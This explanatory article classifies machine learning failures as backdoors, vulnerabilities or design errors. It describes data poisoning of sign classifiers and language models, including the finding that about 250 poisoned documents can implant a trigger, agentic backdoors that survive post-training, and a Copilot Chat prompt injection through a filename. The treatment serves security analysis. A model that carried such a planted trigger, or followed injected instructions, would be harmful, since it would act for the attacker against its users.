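# Classifying machine learning failures: backdoor, vulnerability or foreseeable design error

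## What do "backdoor", "vulnerability" and "design error" mean for a machine learning system?

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Engineers use it when nobody knows how to write the rules, as in recognising objects in photographs or telling spam from ordinary mail. When such a system fails in a strange and specific way, people tend to disagree about what sort of failure it was. Somebody may have planted the behaviour (a backdoor), an attacker may have found a weakness that nobody meant to leave (a vulnerability), or the developer may have overlooked something that a careful person would have checked (a foreseeable design error).

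A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately put into a system and that a particular input or condition, called the *trigger*, sets off. The *payload* is what the system does in response. A *vulnerability* is a weakness, usually unintended, that lets someone make a system break its security policy, the rules for what it must not allow. A *foreseeable design error* is a failure that follows from a design choice and that a reasonably careful developer would have anticipated.

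The three labels depend on different facts, so one failure can fit two or all three of them. "Backdoor" depends on what somebody intended, "vulnerability" on what an outsider can do with the system, and "design error" on what the developer ought to have known.

### How a model gets its behaviour

A road-sign classifier, for example, takes in a photograph, which the computer stores as a long list of numbers, and returns the name of a sign. It multiplies those numbers by other numbers, called *weights*, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sums, and repeats the operation over several layers. This produces a probability for each kind of sign, and the classifier returns the most probable one. A network for images can have millions of weights, and nobody chooses them by hand.

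*Training* is the process that sets them. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, give the standard account. The developer collects example images xᵢ together with their correct labels zᵢ, and picks an objective, the *loss function* L, which measures how far the network's answer lies from the correct label. If F_Θ stands for the network with weights Θ, training looks for the weights that make the total loss smallest:

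Θ* = argmin_Θ Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

The exact minimum usually can't be found, so a training program adjusts the weights step by step towards lower loss and stops when the result is good enough. The developer then measures accuracy on a *validation set*, labelled images not used in training, and accepts the model if it is high enough.

Nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like at any point in this process, and the code that multiplies and adds is the same for a good model and a bad one. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) illustrates a planted flaw in ordinary software with a cash machine. Its program compares the PIN on the card with the number the customer types, and a dishonest programmer adds a few words so that it also accepts 9999 for any card. A reviewer can find those words and delete them. But when a sign classifier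 goes wrong, there may be no such words to find and no programming mistake.

### One misread sign, three histories

Suppose a car's classifier labels a stop sign with a sticker on it as "speed limit". That error could have arisen in at least three ways.

In one of them a supplier poisoned the data. *Data poisoning* means changing training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a chosen way, and Gu and colleagues did this to a detector of US traffic signs. Their dataset held 8,612 images in three broad classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied training images, pasted a mark about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, labelled the marked stop signs "speed limit", and retrained. To lower its loss on this data, the network had to learn to associate the mark with "speed limit", so training itself installed the behaviour. They tried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb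 and a picture of a flower as marks, and the resulting networks labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed limits. On unmarked signs their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained on unpoisoned data, so a buyer who tested only on clean signs would have noticed little wrong. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

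An attacker can also fool a model that was trained without tampering. For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) trained a sign classifier of standard design, then computed where to put black and white stickers on a sign to fool it. An input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong is called an *adversarial example*. The calculation keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for a small change to the picture that pushes the output towards a chosen wrong label. To make the attack work outdoors, they averaged over photographs taken at many distances and angles, confined the changes to patches shaped like graffiti, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The classifier labelled a real stop sign with these stickers "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from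 a moving car. The researchers had full access to the model's weights, which an outsider may not have.

In the remaining history, nobody intended harm. The developer trained and tested the system on clean signs, and it failed on a sign with a band sticker. Marked signs are common. Eykholt and colleagues chose the shape of graffiti for their attack because people expect it on signs and ignore it. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) lists stickers and graffiti as ordinary wear and damage, alongside faded paint, dents and overgrown branches. Test pictures are not hard to get. Volunteers took 5,746 street photographs of fully visible and partly covered signs for *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025). That collection is recent, and a developer in 2017 might have had to send someone out with a camera,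 but this would not have been much work.

*BadNets* tested an unpoisoned network as a control. Its average accuracy was 90.0% on clean signs and 82.0% on signs with the yellow square, so an ordinary sticker caused some errors even without a backdoor. The averages do not show how many of the extra errors were stop signs labelled as speed limits.

### Three questions about the same error

These histories look alike to the driver. "Backdoor" depends on whether the person who put the behaviour into the model did so intentionally, "vulnerability" on whether someone can exploit it, and "foreseeable design error" on whether the developer should have known about it. A person who sticks a computed pattern on a sign means to cause an error but did not create the weakness, so their intention does not make it a backdoor.

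Nothing forces the answers to line up. Seven of the eight possible combinations are easy to picture with the sign:

| What happened | Intended? | Exploitable? | Should the developer have known? | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier poisoned the data; the developer bought it from an unknown seller and checked nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Backdoor, vulnerability, foreseeable design error |
| A supplier poisoned the data; the trigger got past every check a careful buyer would make | Yes | Yes | No | Backdoor, vulnerability |
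| A supplier poisoned the data, but the car always trusts its map over its camera at junctions | Yes | No | No | Backdoor |
| An attacker computed stickers against an honest model whose developer never tried marked signs | No | Yes | Yes | Vulnerability, foreseeable design error |
| An attacker beat an honest, well-tested model with a method nobody had published | No | Yes | No | Vulnerability |
| Low sun on a half-peeled sticker caused the error; nobody can arrange it at will, but routine road tests would have shown it | No | No | Yes | Foreseeable design error |
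| A freak reflection caused the error, and no sensible test plan would have included it | No | No | No | None of the three |

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system, and adds that such faults may or may not be malicious. A backdoor is nearly always a vulnerability, since anyone who learns the trigger can activate it. An untested weakness also tends to become one, because someone can deliberately reproduce an accidental failure, for example with a sticker.

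Whether anyone can exploit a weakness in a model also depends on the rest of the system, so the same weakness can be open to attack in one car and harmless in another. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sticker attacks on four commercial car models. These attacks aim to hide a sign from the car rather than make a stop sign look like a speed limit. The researchers had to compute them on other machine learning models because the cars' own were closed to them. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle, 28 had no effect, although an attack that did work could work every time. The low success rate seems to be partly because the cars' systems remember a detected sign until the car has passed it, so the stickers must hide the sign at every moment when the car could detect it.

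The developer's position is harder to measure, and courts have their own tests of reasonable care. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that designers of self-driving cars have a duty to build control systems that stay safe when the classifier is wrong about a sign, whoever caused the error. Stop signs blow over in the wind, go missing, and appear printed on people's shirts, and detection is never perfect. If this argument is right, an attacker who puts stickers on a sign exposes a fault that the developer already had reason to fix, and the attack does not excuse the developer. The argument concerns the car as a whole, though, and a firm that sells only the classifier might fairly answer that its customer took on that duty.

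Backdoor, vulnerability and foreseeable design error describe different properties of a failure, much as height and weight do for a person, so more than one can apply to the same failure. They therefore don't meet the standard in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996), under which a classification should give each vulnerability only one place, as zoology does with species.

### Where the labels come from

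Researchers were classifying software failures by origin before deep learning. Landwehr and colleagues, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, collected 50 documented security flaws, largely in operating systems, and classified each by how it got in, when it got in and where in the system it was. They separated inadvertent flaws from intentional ones, and divided the intentional flaws into malicious ones, such as Trojan horses and time bombs, and non-malicious ones, such as a remote-debugging feature that also lets intruders in. By their main assignments, 32 of the 50 were inadvertent, 10 malicious and 8 intentional without malice, though they warn that the sample is not representative. They separated intentional from inadvertent flaws because the two call for different defences. More code review and testing should help if most flaws are accidental, but the money may be better spent on trustworthy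 programmers and penetration testing if the serious ones are planted.

Landwehr and colleagues acknowledge that "Characterizing intention is tricky", but they expected people to manage it in practice because hardly anyone creates a Trojan horse by accident. That reasoning is fair for hand-written code but much less safe for a trained model. Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to produce one specific wrong answer in a network that nobody had tampered with, and the term *natural backdoor* now covers a trigger-like weakness that nobody planted in a normally trained model.

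The 1994 scheme also does not record whether the developer should have known about a flaw. "Inadvertent" covers flaws that any reviewer would have caught as well as those that nobody could have. Landwehr and colleagues remark that security flaws are no surprise in systems whose designers paid no particular attention to security. That comes close to a judgement of foreseeability, but they do not record such a judgement for each case.

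Landwehr also co-wrote the 2004 scheme, which is much finer. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints and find 31 likely combinations. Among faults without malice, they distinguish mistakes from bad decisions, such as a trade-off to save money. They also set apart "incompetence faults", which come from people or organisations that lack the skill for the job. A developer who left marked signs out of the tests to cut costs made a bad decision, while one who had no idea how to test a vision system committed an incompetence fault. This category is the closest the older schemes come to "should have known", but it is still a judgement about the person, and a competent developer can miss something foreseeable. Avižienis and colleagues expect that a board of inquiry or a court will often have to make that judgement.

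*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) applies the two-way split to machine learning systems. Written at Microsoft and Harvard for engineers, lawyers and policymakers, it lists 11 intentional failures and 6 unintentional ones. Each cause of the misread stop sign has its own entry. The backdoor entry uses Gu and colleagues' stop sign as its example, computed stickers belong under physical adversarial examples, and the entry for incomplete testing takes its example of a stop sign knocked over by the wind from Gilmer and colleagues.

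Landwehr and colleagues (1994) used "intentional" to describe how a flaw entered a system, whereas Siva Kumar and colleagues (2019) use it for failures caused by an active adversary. Suppose a model with no deliberately planted flaw misreads a road sign because an attacker put stickers on it. The model has an inadvertent flaw under the 1994 scheme, but the failure is intentional under the 2019 one. If the same stickers had landed on the sign by chance, the 2019 scheme would class the failure as unintentional, even though the model and the image were the same. Gilmer and colleagues accept that consequence for adversarial examples, which they define by the attacker's purpose rather than by any property of the input.

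Dividing failures by whether an adversary caused them suits people who must respond to an incident, and Microsoft built the 2019 list into its own development process. But this division again leaves out the developer. For intentional failures, Siva Kumar and colleagues record what the attack compromises, how much the attacker needs to know, and whether the attacker oversteps any authorised access. They do not record what the developer knew or ought to have tested, so the entry on physical adversarial examples has nowhere to note that the same car might have failed on graffiti. They raise duty of care only as an open question about supply-chain attacks, asking whether repositories that host models fail in that duty if they do not check the models for tampering. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by the stage of the system's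 life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but not by the developer's knowledge.

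## What makes a hidden behaviour a deliberate backdoor?

Vendors deliberately put many things into software that customers never notice, such as crash reporting and background updates, and few people call those backdoors. Intention alone therefore doesn't make something a backdoor. Two definitions from software security add conditions, but both were written with devices such as routers and phones in mind, and a trained model fits neither neatly. Machine learning researchers use their own definition, which is easier to measure but leaves out intention.

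### Four components

*Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) defines a backdoor as an intentional construct that compromises a system's expected security by giving access to restricted functions or information. Thomas and Francillon divide it into four components and hold that it would not work without all of them: an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. The input source is where the activating data comes from, such as a network connection or the system clock. The payload leads to the privileged state, in which somebody has access or powers that they should not have.

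One of their examples is a D-Link router. Browsers normally send websites a string that identifies the type of browser, and the router's settings page skipped the password check for any browser that sent one particular string. The table lists this alongside the poisoned sign classifier and a poisoned *agent*, a language model that can run commands on a computer.

| Component | D-Link router | Poisoned sign classifier | Poisoned agent |
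|---|---|---|---|
| Input source | Network connection | Camera | Text that the agent reads |
| Trigger | One fixed browser name | Yellow square on a stop sign | A particular string in the text |
| Payload | Router skips the password check | Network returns "speed limit" | Agent runs the planter's command |
| Privileged state | Visitor has the access of a legitimate user | None in the usual sense | Planter controls the user's computer |

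The agent fits the scheme well, but the classifier has no obvious privileged state. Someone who sticks a yellow square on a stop sign causes an error in another person's car without gaining access to anything. Counting the power to choose the classifier's answer as a privilege would make the privileged-state component exclude very little, because every successful adversarial example would satisfy it too.

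### Deniability

Thomas and Francillon describe a system as a set of states with rules for moving between them. They define "intentional" by comparing four versions of the system: the one the developer had in mind, the one that actually runs, the one the user expects, and the one an analyst reconstructs by taking the system apart. A backdoor appears in the developer's version and the running one but not in the user's. Authorised access, such as an administrator's login, appears in all four.

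An outsider can't look inside the developer's head, so Thomas and Francillon infer intention from how somebody built the thing. They use three grades:

- **Intentional backdoor.** The step from trigger to payload is explicit in the program, as when a line of code compares the password with a fixed string. All eleven real backdoors that they examined, mostly in routers and cameras, have this grade, and they conclude that the implementers should answer for them.
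- **Deniable backdoor.** The step looks like a bug, but other evidence suggests that somebody meant it. Their example is a modified copy of the web server Nginx, which two other researchers built as a demonstration. A malformed request makes the program use variables that nobody gave a starting value, and the leftovers in memory send it into hidden instructions. Forgetting a starting value is a common mistake. The hidden instructions are harder to explain.
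- **Accidental vulnerability.** The step looks like a bug, and there is no evidence of any kind that somebody meant it.

Thomas and Francillon acknowledge that a deniable backdoor and an accidental vulnerability are technically indistinguishable. To tell them apart, an investigator can look up who changed the code and when, or compare two releases and ask whether the change had a legitimate purpose. Thomas and Francillon accept that such evidence relies on human judgement and is not proof.

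They may also be too confident in their top grade. Somebody must have written an explicit check on purpose, but perhaps only as a convenient way to test the device. Manufacturers often give this explanation, and Landwehr and colleagues classified such cases as intentional flaws without malice.

In a trained model the evidence is weaker still, because no line of code compares the input with a trigger. The nearest equivalent is three groups of neurons that Gu and colleagues found in one of their poisoned sign networks, which became active only when the trigger was in the picture. But training formed those groups in response to the data, and normally trained models can contain natural backdoors, so a trigger detector does not prove that somebody planted it. A planted behaviour will therefore usually count as deniable at most if the weights are the only evidence. The training data can be far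 more explicit, since a folder of stop signs with yellow squares, all labelled "speed limit", is about as hard to explain away as a fixed password.

### Intent, consent and access

Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposed a different test, shortly after the FBI had sought a court order to make Apple bypass its own security and both sides had argued over the word. He requires three things together:

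- **Intent.** The mechanism behaves in a way that subverts the purposes its maker disclosed to the owner.
- **Consent.** It is active without the owner's consent. Consent that the owner cannot withdraw does not count.
- **Access.** Somebody whom the maker did not disclose to the owner can control it.

The MyDoom email worm fails the access test. It deceived its victims and ran without their consent, but the variants that Zdziarski considered were self-contained, and nobody could control them after their release. An update service that criminals hijack to spread malware fails the consent test, because the owner agreed to run the service and its maker's purpose has not changed. Zdziarski calls such a service a compromised mechanism.

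Intent is the hardest criterion to settle. Apple's File Relay service ran on millions of devices without their owners' knowledge or consent, and let a paired computer copy data without the backup encryption that was supposed to protect it. Owners could not turn it off, and Zdziarski thought it also met the access test. Apple described it as a diagnostic tool. The service was a backdoor if Apple's engineers meant to bypass the encryption, even for internal use, and a bad design if they overlooked the side effect. Police forensic tools exploited it, but Zdziarski holds that only the manufacturer's intention counts for this criterion.

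Zdziarski's clearest example of a backdoor is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed so that law enforcement could decrypt messages. AT&T put it in a secure telephone whose manual did not mention this. If the manual had, the telephone would have been a disclosed surveillance tool, which Zdziarski considers worse than a backdoor but does not call one. Whether the same circuit counts as a backdoor can therefore depend on whether its purpose is disclosed.

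A poisoned sign classifier seems to pass all three tests, since the buyer neither knew of the behaviour nor agreed to it, and anyone who knows the trigger can use it. But Zdziarski limits his definition to parts of a mechanism that enforces a security boundary, meaning a line between parties or privileges that the system is supposed to maintain. A sign classifier doesn't obviously enforce one. The two frameworks also treat timed triggers differently. If the classifier started misreading signs on a fixed date, the system clock would be a valid input source under Thomas and Francillon's framework, but under Zdziarski's access test the classifier would resemble MyDoom, because nobody could control it after release.

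### What machine learning researchers measure

Gu and colleagues set two conditions. The backdoored model must be accurate enough on the buyer's own test images for the buyer to accept it, and on inputs that contain the trigger it must give answers that differ from those of an honestly trained model. Researchers commonly report this as two rates:

Clean accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[F(xᵢ) = zᵢ]

Attack success rate = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[F(T(xⱼ)) = t]

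Here F(x) is the label that the model returns for image x, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The clean test images are x₁ to xₙ, with correct labels z₁ to zₙ. T adds the trigger to an image, and t is the label that the planter wants. The second sum covers m images whose correct label is not t. If t is "speed limit", for example, the sum leaves out real speed limit signs, because giving them that label doesn't show that the attack worked.

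In an invented example, a buyer tests a classifier on 1,000 clean photographs and it labels 935 correctly, a clean accuracy of 93.5%. An honestly trained classifier of the same design labels 940 correctly, a difference few buyers would notice. The buyer then adds a yellow square to 200 pictures of stop signs. The first classifier labels 184 of them "speed limit", an attack success rate of 92%. The honestly trained classifier does so for 6 of them, or 3%.

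*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also reports *near-trigger accuracy*, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model does not produce the planted behaviour. If the buyer swaps the yellow square for a blue one and the classifier labels only 8 of the 200 signs "speed limit", near-trigger accuracy is 192/200, or 96%. The fault would then be specific to yellow squares rather than to stickers in general.

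None of these numbers depends on anyone's intent. Suppose a town had put yellow inspection labels on its speed limit signs, and an honest developer happened to collect many training photographs there. The model could learn to associate a yellow square with "speed limit", just as it would from poisoned data, and all three rates could be the same.

The original conditions partly depend on intention because they compare the model with an "honestly trained" one. Honest training on the town's photographs would produce the same fault, so by that standard the fault would not be a backdoor. But a buyer rarely has an honestly trained version of the model for comparison, and the two rates do not require one. Someone who plants a backdoor may also not care which wrong answer the model gives. Gu and colleagues tested this case by training a network to mislabel marked signs at random, and its accuracy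 on those signs fell to 1.3%.

### Who can plant one, and when

NIST lists what an attacker might control, including the training data, the model's weights and the source code. Different people have these powers at different stages:

- A **data supplier** acts before training. For a language model that can mean anyone who publishes a web page, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web.
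- A **model vendor**, or a firm hired to do the training, acts during it. Gu and colleagues assume that such a trainer can change the data and the training settings, or even set the weights by hand, as long as the finished model has the design that the buyer ordered and passes the buyer's accuracy test.
- An **insider** at the developer may be able to act at any stage, and may have access to the code and the records as well.
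- A **later modifier** acts after release, by altering a published model and passing it on.

The last person to train a model may not know about a behaviour it contains. Gu and colleagues took a US traffic sign network with a backdoor and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. For a network derived from a US model without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

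This complicates both definitions from software security. In Thomas and Francillon's definition, the "developer" whose intention matters has to be whoever planted the behaviour, and the company that sells the model may be one of the victims. Similarly, Zdziarski counts the remote control component that the Code Red II worm installed on Microsoft web servers as a backdoor, although Microsoft had no part in it.

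### How few documents it takes

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested whether a data supplier needs to provide a large share of the training data to plant a backdoor. In what was then the largest study of its kind, they trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). Each size had about 20 *tokens*, or pieces of words, of training text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

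The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase. The researchers measured the *perplexity* of the models' output, which rises as text becomes less predictable, on 300 prompts with and without the phrase. A rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger phrase raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text.

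They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

The study has clear limits. Gibberish is easy to plant and fairly harmless, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Anthropic also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting pages into the training data. In a smaller experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic *post-training*, the later stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

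Later work has partly filled that gap. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor planted only in the early training data could survive clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that the effect grew with model size. They mostly poisoned 0.1% of the data, a far larger share than 250 documents would be. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend for a different kind of poison, which shifted a model's preference between named things. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Whether a backdoor lasts probably depends on what it does, how it was planted and the size of the model.

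The result also matters for accidents. A document's effect on training doesn't depend on why the document exists, so 250 pages from a broken website that happened to pair an odd string with garbage could presumably have the same effect. That is few enough documents to turn up by chance, as well as for an attacker to supply easily.

### Censorship, off switches and watermarks

Some behaviours are deliberate and hidden, but the developer would say it had every right to include them. Three hypothetical cases show how much the definitions differ.

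Suppose a company trains a chatbot to dodge questions about certain political events and tells nobody. By the machine learning measure this is a backdoor, because the chatbot answers normally until a sensitive topic appears and then reliably gives the answer the company chose. It is not a backdoor in Thomas and Francillon's framework, because neither the user who gets an evasive answer nor anyone else has reached a privileged state. It passes Zdziarski's intent test if the company advertised a frank assistant, and it passes the consent test. It passes the access test only if someone can control the behaviour after release, for example if an undisclosed government office can change the list of topics. If the behaviour is fixed in the weights, nobody can, and "undisclosed censorship" is a more exact description and a serious charge in itself. Accusations against the Chinese models DeepSeek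 and Qwen have raised questions of this kind.

Whether a remote off switch is a backdoor depends almost entirely on disclosure. If the vendor of a sign classifier states in the contract that it can disable the classifier over the network, the switch appears in all four of Thomas and Francillon's versions of the system and is ordinary authorised access. Zdziarski would reach the same result even if the customer could not remove the switch, because the lack of a right to refuse satisfies only his consent test. A secret switch has all four components of a backdoor, with the vendor's power over the customer's car as the privileged state. The vendor might reply that it was not an undisclosed actor, since customers already knew it could send updates. This reply seems weak, because customers who accept repairs have not agreed to a shutdown.

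Watermarks come in at least two forms. One is a faint statistical pattern in everything a model writes. It has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor on any of these definitions, although a vendor may still owe its users an explanation. The other is a set of secret pictures to which a classifier gives odd labels, so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy. Such a classifier has high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate, so these measures alone cannot distinguish the watermark from sabotage. The watermark probably fails Zdziarski's intent test for a backdoor, because the classifier still does what the customer bought it for. That would change if the secret labels could affect real use, for instance if a secret picture were a sticker that might appear on a road.

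### A weakness that passed as poor design

Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for generating the random numbers that software uses to make encryption keys. The NSA supplied it, and it became part of a NIST standard in 2006. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) gives NIST's account of what went wrong.

The method uses two fixed public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Such points can be added together, so a point can also be multiplied by a whole number. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number s. It computes the point sQ and releases most of one coordinate as its random output, then computes sP and takes its next secret number from that. Now suppose that whoever chose the constants knows a number n for which P = nQ. That person can work out the point sQ from the output, guessing the few missing bits, and multiply it by n:

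n(sQ) = s(nQ) = sP

This gives the generator's next secret number, and with it all later output. Anyone else would first have to find n from P and Q, the hard mathematical problem that the generator's security rested on. *Cryptographic Backdooring* (Aumasson, 2015) lists such exclusive access among the marks of a good backdoor, under the intelligence agencies' abbreviation NOBUS, for "no one but us". Another mark is deniability: the weakness looks unintentional and incriminates nobody.

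A backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG would have been easy to deny, because every standard of this kind needs constants, and P and Q look like any other pair of points. Kelsey says that people noticed both the possible backdoor and a slight statistical bias in the output during the standard's development, but that the changes made in response were inadequate. He gives ordinary institutional reasons for this: NIST relied on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves, the editing committee played down outside criticism, and a committee member who wanted existing products to comply championed the method. The security firm RSA made the method the default in its widely used BSAFE library, and Reuters reported in 2013 that RSA had received $10 million to do so. *The strange story of "Extended Random"* points out that RSA's choice could still have been innocent, because NIST had approved the method.

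New evidence about intention emerged in 2013, although the mathematics had not changed. *NIST formally chops NSA-tainted random number generator* (iTnews) reports that documents Edward Snowden leaked that year suggested the NSA had written the algorithm. NIST told users to stop using it, and removed it from the draft revision of its guidance in April 2014. NIST (2014) cited its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence, and did not state that anyone had planted a backdoor. Kelsey, too, says only that the NSA is "alleged" to have chosen the constants for that purpose.

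The case also challenges the idea that a backdoor needs a trigger. The generator behaves the same way for everybody, even when somebody uses n, because the attacker does the secret work on their own computer. One can treat n as the trigger and the recovered secret as the privileged state, but only loosely. Researchers have since borrowed from cryptography to design model backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

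If the NSA chose P and Q with knowledge of n, Dual_EC_DRBG was both a backdoor and a vulnerability. Either way, including it in the standard was a foreseeable design error. Reviewers had pointed out the danger, and the standard described a way to choose the constants that would let their author prove they knew no such secret. According to Kelsey, nobody seems ever to have used that method.

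## When does a weakness that nobody planted count as a vulnerability?

Most weaknesses in machine learning models come from ordinary training, so they can't be classified by anyone's intent. Whether one counts as a vulnerability depends on what the system was supposed to prevent, and people often disagree about that. Most of the disputes concern adversarial examples or *prompt injection*, in which someone places text in material a language model reads and the model follows it as an instruction.

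### The official definitions

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme maintains the main public list of known vulnerabilities and gives each one an identifier, such as CVE-2025-32711. It authorises software companies, researchers and national response teams to assign these identifiers, and a company usually has the first chance to assign them for its own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means the attacker reads what should be secret, changes what should be correct, or stops what should be running. The definition also covers any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". Behaviour with no security impact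 should not count as a vulnerability.

NIST's 2002 guide to risk management described a vulnerability as a flaw or weakness that someone could trigger by accident or exploit on purpose, resulting in a security breach or a violation of the system's security policy. The 2012 revision dropped the reference to policy and described a weakness that a "threat source" could exploit, a term that covers human error and natural disasters as well as attackers. But people still need some idea of what the system was meant to protect before they can call something a weakness.

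In ordinary software, the intended behavior is often obvious even when nobody wrote it down. A bank's website should show customers only their own accounts. If changing a number in the web address brings up a stranger's balance, the bank and the person who reports it will agree that the site has a vulnerability.

How a weakness was introduced mostly doesn't matter under the CVE rules. The rules mention products that somebody has modified to become malicious, for example with a backdoor, and say these "may" count as vulnerabilities. An accidental flaw that meets the definition "should" get an identifier, so the case for giving it one can be stronger than for a planted flaw.

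### Why models fit the definitions badly

A developer who accepts a sign classifier with 90% accuracy accepts that it will misread some signs, so the security policy can't be "never misread a stop sign". Usually nobody has written down an alternative. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) suggest in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that an acceptable error rate could serve as the policy. Suppose a classifier misreads one stop sign in a thousand on ordinary roads, and an attacker finds a sticker that makes it fail every time. Whether the attacker has violated the policy depends on whether the error rate was meant to cover any sign the car might meet or only ordinary traffic. Spring and colleagues concede that security analysts find statistical policies like this hard to reason about.

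Under the CVE rules, a weakness that can only be exploited by a physical attack should not count as a vulnerability unless the product has a feature, claim or policy that defends against such attacks. The examples in the rules involve people who steal a device or get at its hardware, so it is unclear whether putting a sticker on somebody else's road sign is a physical attack in this sense. If it is, whether the car has a vulnerability could depend on what its maker had promised.

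Attacks on models can also be unreliable. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a file whose name contained an instruction. The coding assistant added the name to the user's prompt and followed it, but not on every attempt. Tenable, a security company, rated the flaw as medium. How much comfort a low success rate gives depends on how often the attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

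1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An injected email that works 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts. Emails cost almost nothing to send, whereas an attacker who wants to fool one particular car at one junction may get only one chance.

These weaknesses also can't always be patched. A programmer can delete the cash machine's secret PIN, but retraining a classifier may only replace its errors with errors on other inputs. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that such flaws often involve probabilistic systems and fall outside the usual threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair.

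Under the current CVE rules, none of this is enough to refuse an identifier. The people who assign identifiers should do so whether or not a fix exists, and must not base their decision solely on the fact that a product uses machine learning. If they cannot decide after a reasonable effort, they should assign one so that others can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. However, the ability to bypass an inherently imperfect detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Many reports about language models describe ways around a filter that nobody expected to be perfect.

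### A warning about nearly every neural network

In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, or CERT/CC, published a vulnerability note about a method of training rather than a product. The method was gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights towards lower loss that produces almost every modern neural network. The note applies to classifiers trained this way. Given an input x that the network f labels y, an attacker can look for another input x′ such that

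‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) = y′

where ‖x′ − x‖ measures how far apart the two inputs are, ε is a small limit, and y′ is a different label of the attacker's choice. The search takes between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers. Among CERT/CC's examples was a Tesla that researchers steered into another lane on a closed course with stickers on the road.

CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training the network on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder but not impossible, and adding other defences around it. It notified no vendors because the note didn't describe any particular vendor's product.

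In a 2020 paper on managing such flaws, Galyardt and three of the note's four authors considered what would happen if this one got a CVE identifier. They found that it qualified under the rules of the time. The rules also favoured a single identifier for the whole class, since nobody knew a secure way to train a classifier by gradient descent. There was a precedent in MD5, a cryptographic algorithm with a known weakness and its own identifier.

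Several analysts at CERT/CC disagreed. They argued that nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody is responsible for repairing it, and that an attacker may have no way to feed inputs to a particular model. Many organisations also require their staff to fix every vulnerability that has an identifier within a set time, and here there was no fix to install. They preferred to treat the problem as a general kind of weakness. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a separate list for such weaknesses, already had an entry for systems that handle adversarial inputs badly.

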